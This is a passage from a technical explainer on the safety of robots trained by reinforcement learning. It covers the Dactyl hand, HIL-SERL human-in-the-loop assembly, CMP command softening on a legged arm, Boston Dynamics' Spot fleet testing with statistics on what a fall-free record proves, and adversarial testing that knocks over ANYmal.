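A simulated fall ends in a reset, so simulated training gives no information about cracked housings or the danger to someone standing nearby. Training on hardware also exposed problems that an engineer might not have thought to simulate, such as tethering cables that tangled around the robot, a mattress cover that caught its feet, and a speed estimate that was always too low. The teams that trained on hardware expected falls, so they built foam floors, slack ropes, trigger sets and stand-up routines. A policy trained in simulation can reach a real building before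 anyone has needed to build these, and its first physical fall may then happen near bystanders.

However, training on hardware would not have made these robots safe for service, because the runs are far too short. If a robot goes $T$ minutes without falling, a steady rate of one fall every $T/3$ minutes is still compatible with that record at the usual 95% confidence level. Yang's two runs without a fall total 74 minutes, so the robot could still fall every 25 minutes.

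The same arithmetic applies to robots trained entirely in simulation. *ReLoco* (2026) describes a policy for walking, running and getting up that was used on the humanoid Tiangong 3.0 without further training. The robot walked and ran outdoors for about ten minutes without falling, which is compatible with an average of one fall every three or four minutes. The team then kicked the standing robot 47 times. It stayed up five times, and it fell and got up without help 34 times. The other eight kicks immediately triggered the hardware's protection, which took control away from the policy, so the policy's perfect recovery record covers only the 34 falls in which it stayed in control.

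## Robot arms and hands that learn by trial and error

A robot arm on a fixed base can't fall over, but it can press a connector until the pins bend, jam a part halfway into a slot, drop what it is holding or wear out its own joints. Most of these failures happen while the arm is in contact with an object. Simulators model this contact poorly because tiny errors in shape or friction determine whether a part slides in or sticks.

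The reward differs too. A walking robot receives a small reward at every time step for matching the commanded speed. An arm pushing a memory card into its slot is often rewarded only when the card is in, which a policy that starts with random movements would hardly ever achieve. Engineers call this a sparse reward. The arm also receives the same reward whether it slides the card in gently or rams it in, because the reward doesn't measure force.

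### OpenAI's Dactyl hand

In 2018 OpenAI's Dactyl project trained a robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a requested orientation. The hand has five fingers and a wrist, with 24 degrees of freedom, and 20 motors move it by pulling on 40 tendons. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a reward given at each step, equal to the angle by which the block had moved closer to its target. The policy got 5 more for coming within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of the target and lost 20 for dropping the block.

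All the training took place in simulation, with randomized friction, masses, motor strength and gravity. The policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience, which took 50 hours on 384 machines. Without randomization, training needed only 3 years of simulated experience and took 1.5 hours. On the real hand, the policy trained with randomization managed a median of 13 rotations in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck, while the one trained without it had a median of zero. But the randomized policy had a median of 50 in simulation, the most a trial allowed. Its ten trials on the real hand ranged from 1 to 50 rotations.

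The hand also kept breaking. Andrychowicz and colleagues call breakages one of the key challenges of the project. The joint that tilts the wrist up and down failed most often, probably because it carries the largest load, and tilting it down was also the most common way to drop the block. So the team locked that joint and trained the policy a little further. The median rose from 13 to 28.5, although locking the wrist had made almost no difference in simulation. (The comparison is rough, since each figure comes from ten trials, and repairs between sessions changed the hand.)

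The policy could not have learned to protect the wrist during training, because the simulator applied torque directly to the joints and had no tendons that could wear out, and the reward had no term for load. On the real hand, a low-level controller clipped each target angle to the joint's valid range. This limits the angles the policy can command, but a finger that meets resistance on the way to a valid angle can still strain its tendon.

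The follow-up project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), used a wider pulley at the wrist to reduce the stress on the tendon, which then lasted more than three times as long. The hands in both projects worked inside a cage that also held the tracking cameras. The hand in *DeXtreme* (2022) could do a similar task in an open laboratory.

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that robot hands still usually learn to turn objects in simulation, because people find these skills hard to demonstrate. Some newer systems add a little real-world data. One pen-spinning system used fewer than 50 real recordings to adjust a policy trained in simulation.

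### Assembly with a person at the controls

For tasks such as plugging in connectors, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, trained on the real parts instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, call their system HIL-SERL. For each task, they proceeded roughly like this:

1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns from these to recognize success in camera images, and its verdict becomes the reward: positive for a finished task and zero otherwise.
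2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The arm practises. An off-policy algorithm updates the policy, drawing half of its data from the demonstrations and half from the arm's own attempts.
4. The operator watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the gripper in any direction, when the arm is stuck or heading for a state it can't recover from. The algorithm stores these corrections with the demonstrations as well as with the practice data.

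In most of the results below, the imitation policies learned from the same number of human demonstrations and corrections. For the last two tasks, they learned from a larger set of demonstrations.

| Task | Training | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s / 4.8 s |
| Insert a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s / 3.3 s |
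| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s / 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel, two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s / 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s / 7.2 s |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | No figure |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s / 3.8 s |

Each success rate comes from 100 trials. Succeeding in all 100 is remarkable after so little training, but it is compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. At 4.8 seconds per memory card, that rate would mean a failure every two to three minutes, so factory operators would want a much longer test.

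With 200 demonstrations but no human corrections, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard. Luo and colleagues report intervention as the share of time steps under human control, which was highest at the start of training and fell to 0% by the end. The final policies could also recover from some disturbances without human help. When someone forced the gripper open during the dashboard task, the arms picked the panel up again.

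The policies are fast because the discount factor makes an early success worth more than a late one. With $\gamma = 0.97$ and ten decisions a second (illustrative values), a success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.23 at the start of the attempt, and one after 8.3 seconds only 0.08. The reward therefore favours speed, but it favours gentleness only when rough handling makes the task fail, as with the memory card, where slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper.

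### How a soft controller limits force

The main physical safeguard came from *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system by the same group. The policy chooses a target position for the gripper 10 times a second. A controller running 1,000 times a second pulls the gripper toward that target with the same spring-and-damper law as a walking robot's knee, plus some correction terms. Here the stiffness $k_p$ and the damping $k_d$ act on the gap between the gripper and its target. Engineers call this impedance control. An arm with a soft spring is compliant, meaning it gives way when something pushes back.

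Suppose $k_p$ is 1,000 newtons per metre (again illustrative) and the policy sets a target 10 centimetres below a tabletop. The gripper stops at the table, the gap between it and the target stays at 10 centimetres, and the arm presses down with 100 newtons. To prevent this, the fast controller limits the gap to $\Delta$ by replacing any target farther away with one at distance $\Delta$. With $\Delta$ at 5 millimetres, the arm presses on the table with at most 5 newtons, wherever the policy sets the target.

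The limit comes with a short proof. Between two cycles of a controller running at frequency $f$, the gap can at most swing from $-\Delta$ to $+\Delta$, so it changes no faster than $2\Delta f$, and

$$|F_{\text{spring and damper}}| \le k_p\Delta + 2k_d\Delta f$$

This bound is very loose. If $k_d$ is 50 newton-seconds per metre, the bound is 505 newtons, about a hundred times the force of the arm pressing on the table. Reaching that force would require the gap to change at 10 metres a second, which won't happen while the gripper rests on a surface. The bound also leaves out the correction terms and the momentum of a moving arm, so it is of little use for judging a collision with a person, which has separate limits.

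Clipping in the fast controller lets the target advance 100 times for every decision the policy makes, so the arm still moves quickly through free space. If the policy's own steps were clipped instead, the arm would take far too long to reach a delicate circuit board, which may require a $\Delta$ of a few micrometres. Luo, Hu and colleagues also considered a force sensor but decided against it because such sensors are noisy and hard to calibrate, and it isn't obvious how the arm should move once it reaches the force threshold.

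In HIL-SERL, the clip is a formal limit and the operator provides human vigilance, so they catch different problems. An operator can't stop a spike in force, because people need a few tenths of a second to react and the fast controller completes a few hundred cycles in that time. But an operator can see that the arm is about to knock over the workpiece, which the controller can't detect. The other measures are weaker. For example, the team started each attempt from a random position within a set area, but that doesn't restrict where the arm goes next.

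The safeguards seem to have protected fragile parts, since the computer started up after the robot assembled its motherboard. However, the operator's two jobs, protecting the hardware and helping the policy learn, conflict. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improves faster if the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets it explore. They also warn that long interventions ending in success make the critic overestimate values. An operator who only wanted to protect the hardware would probably step in earlier and stay in control longer.

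The Jenga and pan-flipping tasks are the least protected. In both, the policy accelerates the arm by commanding forces directly, without the position-tracking controller, and the arm moves too fast for useful corrections. Neither the clip nor the operator therefore appears to have offered much protection.

### Correcting large models on real robots

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task. A vision-language-action model is a much larger network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It is usually trained first to copy demonstrations of many tasks. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to improve such models on real robots.

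In *π\*0.6*, Ren, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained a model on a combination of demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and takeovers by expert operators. Their method, RECAP, indicates to the model whether an action led to a better or worse result than expected, so it can learn from poor attempts without simply copying them. The resulting model could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso on a professional machine.

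*BEE* (2026) addresses the few moments in a long task when a millimetre's error can undo all earlier progress. Alongside the policy, a second network learns how a person would correct each proposed movement and how consistent those corrections are in each direction. If operators always shift a plug sideways by the same amount but vary in how high they hold it, the policy must match their sideways movement closely but has more freedom in height. In tests on three real tasks and one simulated task, the method averaged a 91.2% success rate, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods with the same amount of practice data. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

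This learned preference, which the BEE team calls a constraint, keeps the policy near what a person would have done but doesn't limit force or position. If the operators tend to press too hard, the policy will presumably learn that too. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoids in a similar way, treats human interventions as unreliable data because they are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong.

These models are also slow. They typically compute a few times a second, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), while the robot needs commands tens of times a second. The model therefore usually outputs a short sequence of movements at once. If a part jams in the middle of a sequence, the model may not respond until its next computation, so a faster controller has to limit the force in the meantime.

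### Where failures start

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the safety of robots that perform multi-step manipulation tasks. It divides safety measures into those that act during planning, those that shape the policy's actions, and those that work while the robot is moving. It finds that an error can start in one of these layers and cause harm in another. For example, a robot may misread an instruction or misjudge a scene and carry on normally for several steps, until it touches something and the part jams or the force gets too high.

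When a robot picks up a plug slightly crooked, the error isn't visible until the plug reaches the socket. A force limit can then protect the pins, but the plug still won't go in. The robot has to detect the bad grip and correct it. The HIL-SERL policy for USB cables learned to do this by letting go and gripping again.

Kim and colleagues also warn that a robot can complete a task despite unstable grasps, near misses and excessive force. Most of the standard benchmarks they discuss count only completion. They cite one newer method whose tests count a trial as failed if the force stays above 30 newtons for three consecutive steps, even if the robot finishes the task. HIL-SERL's success rates have no such condition, so even a perfect score does not show how high the peak forces were.

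The review separates formal proofs, statistical estimates of risk, and observation. Proofs about contact exist mainly for simplified models of how objects touch, and most other evidence is observation in particular tests. The review covers published methods, not accident records, so it can't show how often each kind of failure happens in service.

It calls handing control to a person the most reliable measure once a robot can no longer safely continue alone. The poor interventions in *ROVE* may not contradict this, because a person may be good at judging that a robot should stop but clumsy at steering it. Timing the handover is also difficult, because a dangerous course of action can look reasonable until it is too late to recover.

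### An arm on a walking robot

Mounting an arm on a walking robot, a combination called loco-manipulation, brings back the risk of falling. In *CMP*, Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) mounted an arm on a Unitree Go2 quadruped and used one policy to control both the arm and the legs. The robot can reach farther because it can lean and step toward a target, but a bad target can now make it fall. The policy had mostly learned to reach forward, and when given a target to one side, it moved so aggressively that the base lost its balance.

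A bad target can come from the robot's own navigation error as well as from a person. The robot estimates its position from a camera and an inertial sensor, and if that estimate drifts, a target fixed in the room appears to move. The robot then reaches violently for the target and may fall.

CMP, the team's remedy, adjusts the command before it reaches the part of the policy that drives the joints. An encoder compresses the requested movement into a list of numbers $z$. Training arranges these lists so that movements the robot can perform safely lie near zero and risky ones lie farther out. During operation, the system shrinks any list whose length exceeds a radius $R$:

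$$z_{\text{safe}} = z \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{R}{\|z\|}\right)$$

With $R = 2$, a command of length 3 shrinks by a third. The robot then attempts something similar but milder, such as a small turn in place of a lunge to the side. On the real robot, the team compared CMP with the unprotected policy and two other learned safety methods, running each 15 times at every level of difficulty:

| Method | Survived, familiar movements | Survived, moderately unfamiliar | Survived, extreme |
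|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected policy | 12 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Latent Shielding | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Neural control barrier function | 12 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| CMP | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

In simulations with targets behind the robot, CMP raised survival from 4.7% to 46.9%, but the gripper still missed its target by an average of 79 centimetres. Reducing the radius to 1 raised survival to 82.5% but increased the average targeting error in ordinary tasks from 4.5 to 15.6 centimetres.

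Cheng and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they write that CMP brings safety closer to an absolute guarantee than ever. Their argument depends on a network that estimates how safe each command is, and they acknowledge that the network can be overconfident. In one of the three hardware failures, the robot began to oscillate, and in the other two, the milder command was still unsafe. They also removed the gripper for some of the reaching tests to prevent damage, so those tests don't show how the robot would balance with a heavy object at the end of its arm.

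They chose to soften commands partly because stopping is also risky. A fixed arm can usually freeze when something goes wrong, but an abrupt emergency stop can throw a legged robot off balance.

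## Spot: a learned walking policy in a commercial robot

Spot is a four-legged robot that the American company Boston Dynamics has sold since 2020, for about 75,000 dollars according to Popular Science's *Watch Spot the robot dog nail a triple backflip*. Customers use it mainly on industrial sites, for jobs such as inspecting factories. In early 2024, the company added a learned policy to Spot's walking controller in software release 4.0, which existing customers received as an ordinary update. The company needed much more evidence before releasing this policy than developers needed for those in the last two sections, because it runs day and night in customers' buildings, while the earlier ones mostly ran for minutes or hours with their developers nearby.

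### From dozens of controllers to one

Spot's earlier controller relied on model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a simplified physical model of the robot to predict its upcoming movement, and computes the commands with the best predicted result within stated limits. It carries out the first moments of that plan, then reads the sensors and computes a new one. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this works well as long as the model behaves like the real robot and engineers can express the controller's goals as objectives and constraints.

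A legged robot also has to choose a pattern of steps. Spot ran dozens of MPC controllers in parallel in less than a millisecond, each with its own step plan, based on the state of the robot and the terrain. It then followed the plan that a scoring function rated highest.

With this design, Spot already went hundreds of hours between falls on average. But running so many controllers used a lot of computing power and energy, and the scoring function was hard to improve. At one customer's site, for example, Spot has to step over the edge of a liquid-containment basin onto a floor that may be wet or greasy. An engineer could change the scores to favour higher steps there, but Spot uses the same function everywhere else, so the change might make the robot worse on stairs.

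Release 4.0 replaced the parallel search with a neural network that guides a single MPC controller. The network presumably makes the choices the search used to make, such as when and where to step, while the model-based controller still works out how to move the body and legs. The A1 experiments of Yang and colleagues divided the work similarly. The change is hard to see from the outside, and a year later IEEE Spectrum's *Reinforcement Learning Triples Spot's Running Speed* (2025) described Spot's shipped controller as based on MPC and didn't mention a learned part.

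The hybrid limits the damage a bad decision by the network can do, because the decision still passes through a controller with its own limits. However, the controller applies those limits to its model of the robot, which may be wrong about the floor. Suppose the controller assumes a friction coefficient of 0.6 and plans a step whose sideways force is half its downward force. The step is within the calculated limit, but if the floor is greasy and the real coefficient is 0.2, the foot slips. Boston Dynamics acknowledges that the hybrid largely inherits its model's limitations, and was already testing other designs in 2024, including one that could climb boxes more than 70 centimetres high.

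### Running without the model

The company also began selling a research kit that lets outside teams control Spot's joints directly. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the kit to run the robot at 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the default top speed of 1.6. They worked at the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory that had helped develop the kit. Their policy is end-to-end, meaning one network turns sensor readings into joint targets with no MPC controller in between.

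The training follows the usual recipe, with PPO, randomized friction and random pushes. The new part is a way of correcting the simulator with data from the real robot:

1. The team trained a policy in the uncorrected simulator and ran it on Spot. The robot followed four sequences of commands, five times each, while the team recorded joint angles, joint speeds and the policy's outputs.
2. They ran the same commands in simulation and measured how much the two collections of data differed. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. A moment-by-moment comparison would have been misleading, because small errors add up and the two runs drift apart.
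3. A search algorithm adjusted eight numbers in the simulator that describe joint friction and the torque available at each joint speed. It tried ten settings in each of 100 rounds, moving toward those that matched the real data best.
4. The team trained a new policy in the corrected simulator.

One pass through these steps raised the top speed from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second. The next obstacle was the battery, which could not supply enough power, Farbod Farshidian of the RAI Institute told IEEE Spectrum. The simulator did not model the battery, so the simulated legs swung forward faster than the real ones. A torque constraint on each joint would not necessarily have captured this problem, because all twelve joints can stay within their limits and together still draw too much power.

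Miller and colleagues also tested the policy, which doesn't use the robot's cameras, on plexiglass covered with soapy water. The robot recovered from slips and stayed up even after a knee hit the ground, but they don't report how often it fell. Spot has more than ten times as much kinetic energy at 5.2 metres per second as at 1.6, so a fall or collision at the higher speed could do far more damage. The December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* requires buyers of the research licence to acknowledge that joint-level programming may make the robot behave in unexpected ways.

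Other researchers have combined learned policies and planners differently. In *Sumo* (2026), a predictive controller tries out possible commands and a learned policy carries out the chosen ones, so the network is now below the planner. The joints then stay within any limits the planner respects only if the network follows the planner's commands accurately. In *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), a learned policy sets some joint targets and conventional planners set the rest.

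### A test fleet that runs day and night

Boston Dynamics trained the production policy in over a million simulations with random stair dimensions, ground roughness and friction. The reward favoured following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. This produces a policy that does better on average in the simulated environments, but the company wanted to know whether it would also do better on real robots. Its tests go roughly like this:

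1. In simulation, engineers make scenarios gradually harder, for example by lowering the friction to find the slipperiest floor that the robot can cross reliably. They also check that the new policy is no worse in hundreds of scenarios that the existing controller handles well.
2. The policy then moves to an internal fleet of real robots that walk indoors and outdoors, on various stairs and floors, and in simulated weather. The fleet runs for over 2,000 hours a week, which is equivalent to about 12 robots that never stop.
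3. Engineers review the logs. If they can reproduce a fall in the simulator, they add it to the scenarios for training or for evaluation.
4. They retrain the policy and test it again. A policy is ready for customers after thousands of hours of simulated and real operation.

If a staircase that caused a fall goes into the training set in step 3 rather than the evaluation set, the policy can learn to climb it, but success on that staircase is no longer independent evidence that the policy can climb unfamiliar ones.

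The loop also cannot prepare the policy for falls involving conditions that the simulator cannot represent. As retraining removes the falls that the simulator can reproduce, the ones it cannot reproduce will probably make up a growing share of those that remain.

Boston Dynamics reported that robots with the new policy fell less often, both in its own fleet and at customers' sites, but it gave no new figure for the time between falls. Its chief technology officer, Aaron Saunders, gave a talk on the subject the same month, and a report of that talk in GretAi's *Boston Dynamics Releases Updated Spot Variant for Research Purposes* (2024) gives an average of one fall every 50 kilometres.

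One fall per 50 kilometres is hard to reconcile with hundreds of hours between falls, since Spot can walk that far in under nine hours at its top speed. Perhaps the hours include a lot of standing still, or the two figures come from different groups of robots. Spots around the world were together walking nearly the circumference of the Earth every three months, so at one fall per 50 kilometres they would have fallen about 800 times, or roughly nine times a day.

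### What a clean record can establish

Suppose that some kind of accident happens at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that one accident doesn't affect the chance of another. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

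The same 95% upper bound on the rate gave the earlier figure of one fall every 25 minutes for the A1. At 2,000 hours a week, the bound works out as follows:

| Time without an accident | Fleet hours | Rate the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2,000 | At most one per 667 hours |
| 10 weeks | 20,000 | At most one per 6,700 hours |
| 1 year | 104,000 | At most one per 35,000 hours |
| 29 years | 3 million | At most one per million hours |

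The last row is around the level that machinery standards often require of a safety function, such as an emergency stop. Demonstrating that level would take 29 years, and no company will test one version of its software for that long. A fleet ten times the size would still need almost three years.

Ordinary falls are much easier to study because they happen often. If Spot falls every 300 hours (an illustrative figure within the company's "hundreds"), the test fleet will see about seven falls in a week. A new policy that halves the rate would cut this to three or four, which could easily be luck. Over ten weeks, though, the totals would be about 67 and 33, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce. The company can therefore use the fleet to find out fairly quickly whether a new policy reduces falls, but not to confirm directly that serious accidents, such as Spot falling down a staircase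 onto someone, are rare enough.

### The case for relying on tests

The best argument for relying mainly on fleet tests for assurance is that they use real motors on real ground, so they can reveal failures that no engineer thought to put into a model. Even a proof that the robot stays upright would depend on a model of the motors and the ground. The company can also test a neural network and a conventional controller in exactly the same way and compare them directly.

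A constraint would probably not have prevented many of Spot's falls either. When a foot slips on grease, it is usually because the controller had not detected the grease, and a limit on torque or tilt would not help detect it.

The tests also don't have to rule out every serious accident by themselves, because the injury rate is the fall rate multiplied by the chance that a fall injures someone. Fleet testing measures the fall rate, and the customer can reduce the chance of injury by keeping people away from the robot. If one fall in 1,000 injures someone (again illustrative), a robot that falls every 300 hours will cause one injury per 300,000 hours. The fleet would have to run for almost nine years to support that figure solely from a record with no injuries.

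Boston Dynamics relies on keeping people away from Spot. Its *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) restricts Spot with its arm to professional use in industrial, restricted or controlled environments, and requires customers to do their own risk assessment. The company expects bystanders to be near the robot only briefly during automatic missions. Its *Spot User Guide* (2020) warns people never to work below an elevated Spot, because the robot can kill someone if it falls. On a site that follows these rules, a fall every few hundred hours is mainly a maintenance problem.

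For some hazards the company uses hard limits instead. Each joint of the arm except the gripper has a mechanical clutch that slips above a certain torque, whatever the software commands. The clutch is a constraint in the strictest sense, and it works because the hazard is a force at a single joint. Neither a clutch nor the stop function can keep the robot balanced. The stop function cuts power to the motors within 200 milliseconds, and the robot, which weighs 40.5 kilograms with its arm, then collapses and may tip over if it is on stairs or a slope. The manual therefore advises operators to assume a stopping distance of up to 1.2 metres at the front and rear and 2 metres at the sides.

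### Where the hours stop counting

Strictly speaking, a retrained policy is a new policy with no test hours. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update* dates release 5.0 to May 2025, and The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 with new Spot Cam* (2026) appeared the following January. Even if the fleet had run a single version for those eight months without a serious accident, its 70,000 hours would support a claim of at most one such accident per 23,000 hours.

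Some evidence surely carries over from one version to the next when the change is small, but how much is a matter of judgement. Retraining to fix a problem on one floor can also alter how the robot walks on every other floor, as changing the old scoring function could. To address this risk, the company retests hundreds of old scenarios in simulation.

The walking policy is also only one part of each release. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* list a fault, fixed in 4.0.1, in which the robot might stay powered after a program commanded it to switch off. Release 4.1.0 added an optional planner that lets the robot stray up to 6 metres from its recorded route, instead of 1.5, and the company cautions that the robot may walk into a hazardous area. The robot could then use the same policy on ground that it would never have reached under the previous release.

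The hours also have to cover the conditions a robot will face. If the fleet spends 1% of its time on greasy floors, that is 20 hours a week, and a week without a fall there only supports the claim that the robots fall less than once per 6.7 hours on grease. A customer whose robot patrols a greasy floor all day can't rely on the fleet's overall average. Repeating the same routine is also an inefficient way to find rare combinations of conditions, so researchers working with ANYmal have searched for failures deliberately.

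People put robots in situations that a walking test may not include. Boston Dynamics' *Safe Handling for Spot* warns that lifting the robot while it is switched on can cause injury, because it may flail its legs trying to balance. The fleet's walking hours, however many, provide no evidence about this risk unless someone also picks the robots up.

Boston Dynamics is now trying Spot in a very different setting. Popa (2026), in *Boston Dynamics is testing Spot as a package delivery robot*, describes a Spot with a conveyor belt on it that carries parcels about 50 feet from delivery vans to front doors. The company's terms of sale say Spot is not intended for use in homes or near children, except as its documentation provides. Children may well be on a front path, even if it is not quite part of a home, and the company can't fence it off. If one fall in 20 injured someone there, instead of one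 in 1,000, a robot that still fell every 300 hours would injure someone every 6,000 hours.

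## ANYmal: searching for the conditions that make a robust controller fall

Test fleets find falls by having robots walk until they fall. Researchers at ETH Zurich tried a more direct method on ANYmal by training a second neural network to make it fall. This was difficult because ANYmal had used learned controllers to walk up a mountain and through underground tunnels without a reported fall.

### How ANYmal earned its reputation

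The first step was to get a policy trained in simulation to work on the real robot. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) recorded less than four minutes of joint movement on ANYmal and used the data to train a neural network that models the joints, as Rudin and colleagues later did. They then built this network into the simulator. Policies trained with either of two more conventional motor models could not take a single step without falling. With the learned model, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% above its previous record. It also got up from all nine positions the team laid it in.

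Those results came from flat floors. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) used the teacher and student method described earlier to train a policy that walks without a camera or laser scanner. The simulated ground was always rigid, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow, loose rubble and running water. The policy also controlled two ANYmals through four 60-minute missions without a failure in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition for robots underground.

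A blind robot has to bump into a step before it can react. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal a map of the ground's height and trained its policy with faulty maps, so that it could rely on what it felt through its legs when the map was wrong. ANYmal then completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner suggests for people. In the competition's final, which the team won, four robots covered more than 1,700 metres. No robot fell on either occasion.

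By the rule used for Spot's test fleet, 3.9 kilometres without a fall is still compatible with one fall every 1.3 kilometres. Miki and colleagues also reported that the robot cannot see the ground behind the edge of a cliff, so the policy treats the surface as continuous and the robot may step off.

### Training the adversary

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, set out to find less obvious weaknesses. Miki and Lee were on the team, so they were attacking their own controller. The second network, called the adversary, receives the same observations as the walking policy and outputs a disturbance 50 times a second. Against Miki's controller it could change three things:

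| Disturbance | Limit | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded velocity | 0.5 m/s forward or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning | A bad command from an operator or navigation program |
| Measured orientation of the body | 3° of error about each axis | Errors in the robot's own estimate |
| Force on the feet | 15 newtons along each axis | Stumbling and slipping |

These limits are modest. A force of 15 newtons is about 3% of the weight of a robot of about 50 kilograms. Each disturbance could also change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error took at least a fifth of a second to grow from zero to 3°. The team did not disturb the joint sensor readings because their errors are negligible. They also did not disturb the height map, but only because its 208 numbers were probably too many for the method to attack effectively.

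The adversary learns by PPO, like most walking policies. At each step it receives roughly

$$r = -1 + 0.1\,g_z + 0.05\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + 5\sum_j \max\left(\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}}-1,\ 0\right)$$

The $-1$ applies while the robot stays up, so a quick fall scores best. The other terms provide feedback before the robot falls. The value $g_z$ rises from $-1$ toward 1 as the body tips over, $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ measure how fast the body rolls and pitches, and the last term rewards torques above a joint's limit $\tau_{\text{lim},j}$.

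Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler reward for the adversary, the negative of the robot's own reward, but the robot did not fall. Most of the robot's reward measures how well it follows commands, so the adversary gained more by keeping the robot walking badly than by ending the episode with a fall.

Without further restrictions, the adversary tended to flip its disturbances between their extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do. To make the disturbances smoother, the team added a penalty proportional to the product of the norms of the layers in the adversary's network. A layer's norm here is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one of its neurons. The product limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input. If three layers have norms of 2, 2 and 1.5, changing every input by up to 0.1 can change an output by at most 0.6.

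### What made the robots fall

The team first attacked a simple blind policy on flat ground in simulation, which they had trained with Rudin and colleagues' 2021 code. The adversary could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. It made the robot fall every time, whereas four standard tests, including constant pushes and maximum pushes in random directions, caused no falls in 1,000 trials.

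These results are compatible because a dangerous sequence can be extremely rare among random ones. Suppose each push can go in one of four directions, and the robot falls only after a specific sequence of ten pushes. A random sequence of ten then has about a one-in-a-million chance of making it fall. The adversary can find the sequence gradually, because its reward improves whenever a push tilts the robot a little further.

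People are not very good at this search either. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to knock over the same simulated robot, using joysticks to control pushes and some of the commands. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded. The robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds in those three volunteers' successful attacks. The robot lasted 1.38 seconds against an adversary limited to five decisions a second and without access to the joint readings.

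Miki's controller was harder to defeat. Within the limits, no single type of disturbance made it fall, but any two together did. On simulated stairs, the adversary used commands to turn the robot toward an edge and then made it fall there. Adversaries with different reward weights made the body hit a front leg or pushed a knee motor past its torque limit.

On the real ANYmal, the team attacked only the commands and the orientation estimate, because they could not reproduce the simulated foot forces accurately. The robot stayed up when the orientation error was limited to 2°, and lost its balance when the limit was 3°. The simulation had predicted both outcomes. To protect the hardware, the team stopped the robot before it hit the floor.

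Other researchers have tested a torque constraint on ANYmal, but it would not correct a wrong orientation estimate. A safety filter that used the same estimate would also be affected by the error. Stricter limits on commands might have stopped the hardware attack, since orientation errors alone did not make the robot fall. In simulation, however, orientation errors combined with foot forces made it fall without any change to its commands.

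Shi and colleagues also made a simulated Unitree A1 fall while a model predictive controller was running it, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks.

### Are these disturbances too unlikely to matter?

A real robot will almost certainly never encounter the exact sequence that an adversary finds. Ordinary sensor errors are not chosen to topple it, and the 1,000 random trials suggest that harmful combinations are rare. The search also gives no probability of a fall, so fleet testing is much better for estimating how often a customer should expect one.

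The errors are realistic in size, though. Shi and colleagues compared ANYmal's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements while the robot crossed a flat indoor floor, and the error peaked at almost 3°. They add that errors grow significantly on uneven or slippery ground. ANYmal evidently walks through many errors of this size without falling, so the timing must matter too. But the timing of real errors depends partly on the robot's movement. The estimator treats a foot on the ground as stationary, so a slip can corrupt the estimate just when the robot most needs it to be accurate.

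Rare events also happen more often in a larger fleet. If a dangerous combination has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any minute (again illustrative), a single robot walking continuously would encounter it about once every two years, while a fleet of a thousand would encounter it about every 17 hours.

Some disturbances may also be deliberate. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites the ANYmal experiments as evidence that an attacker could exploit the moments in a stride when a robot is least stable. Random trials would greatly underestimate that risk.

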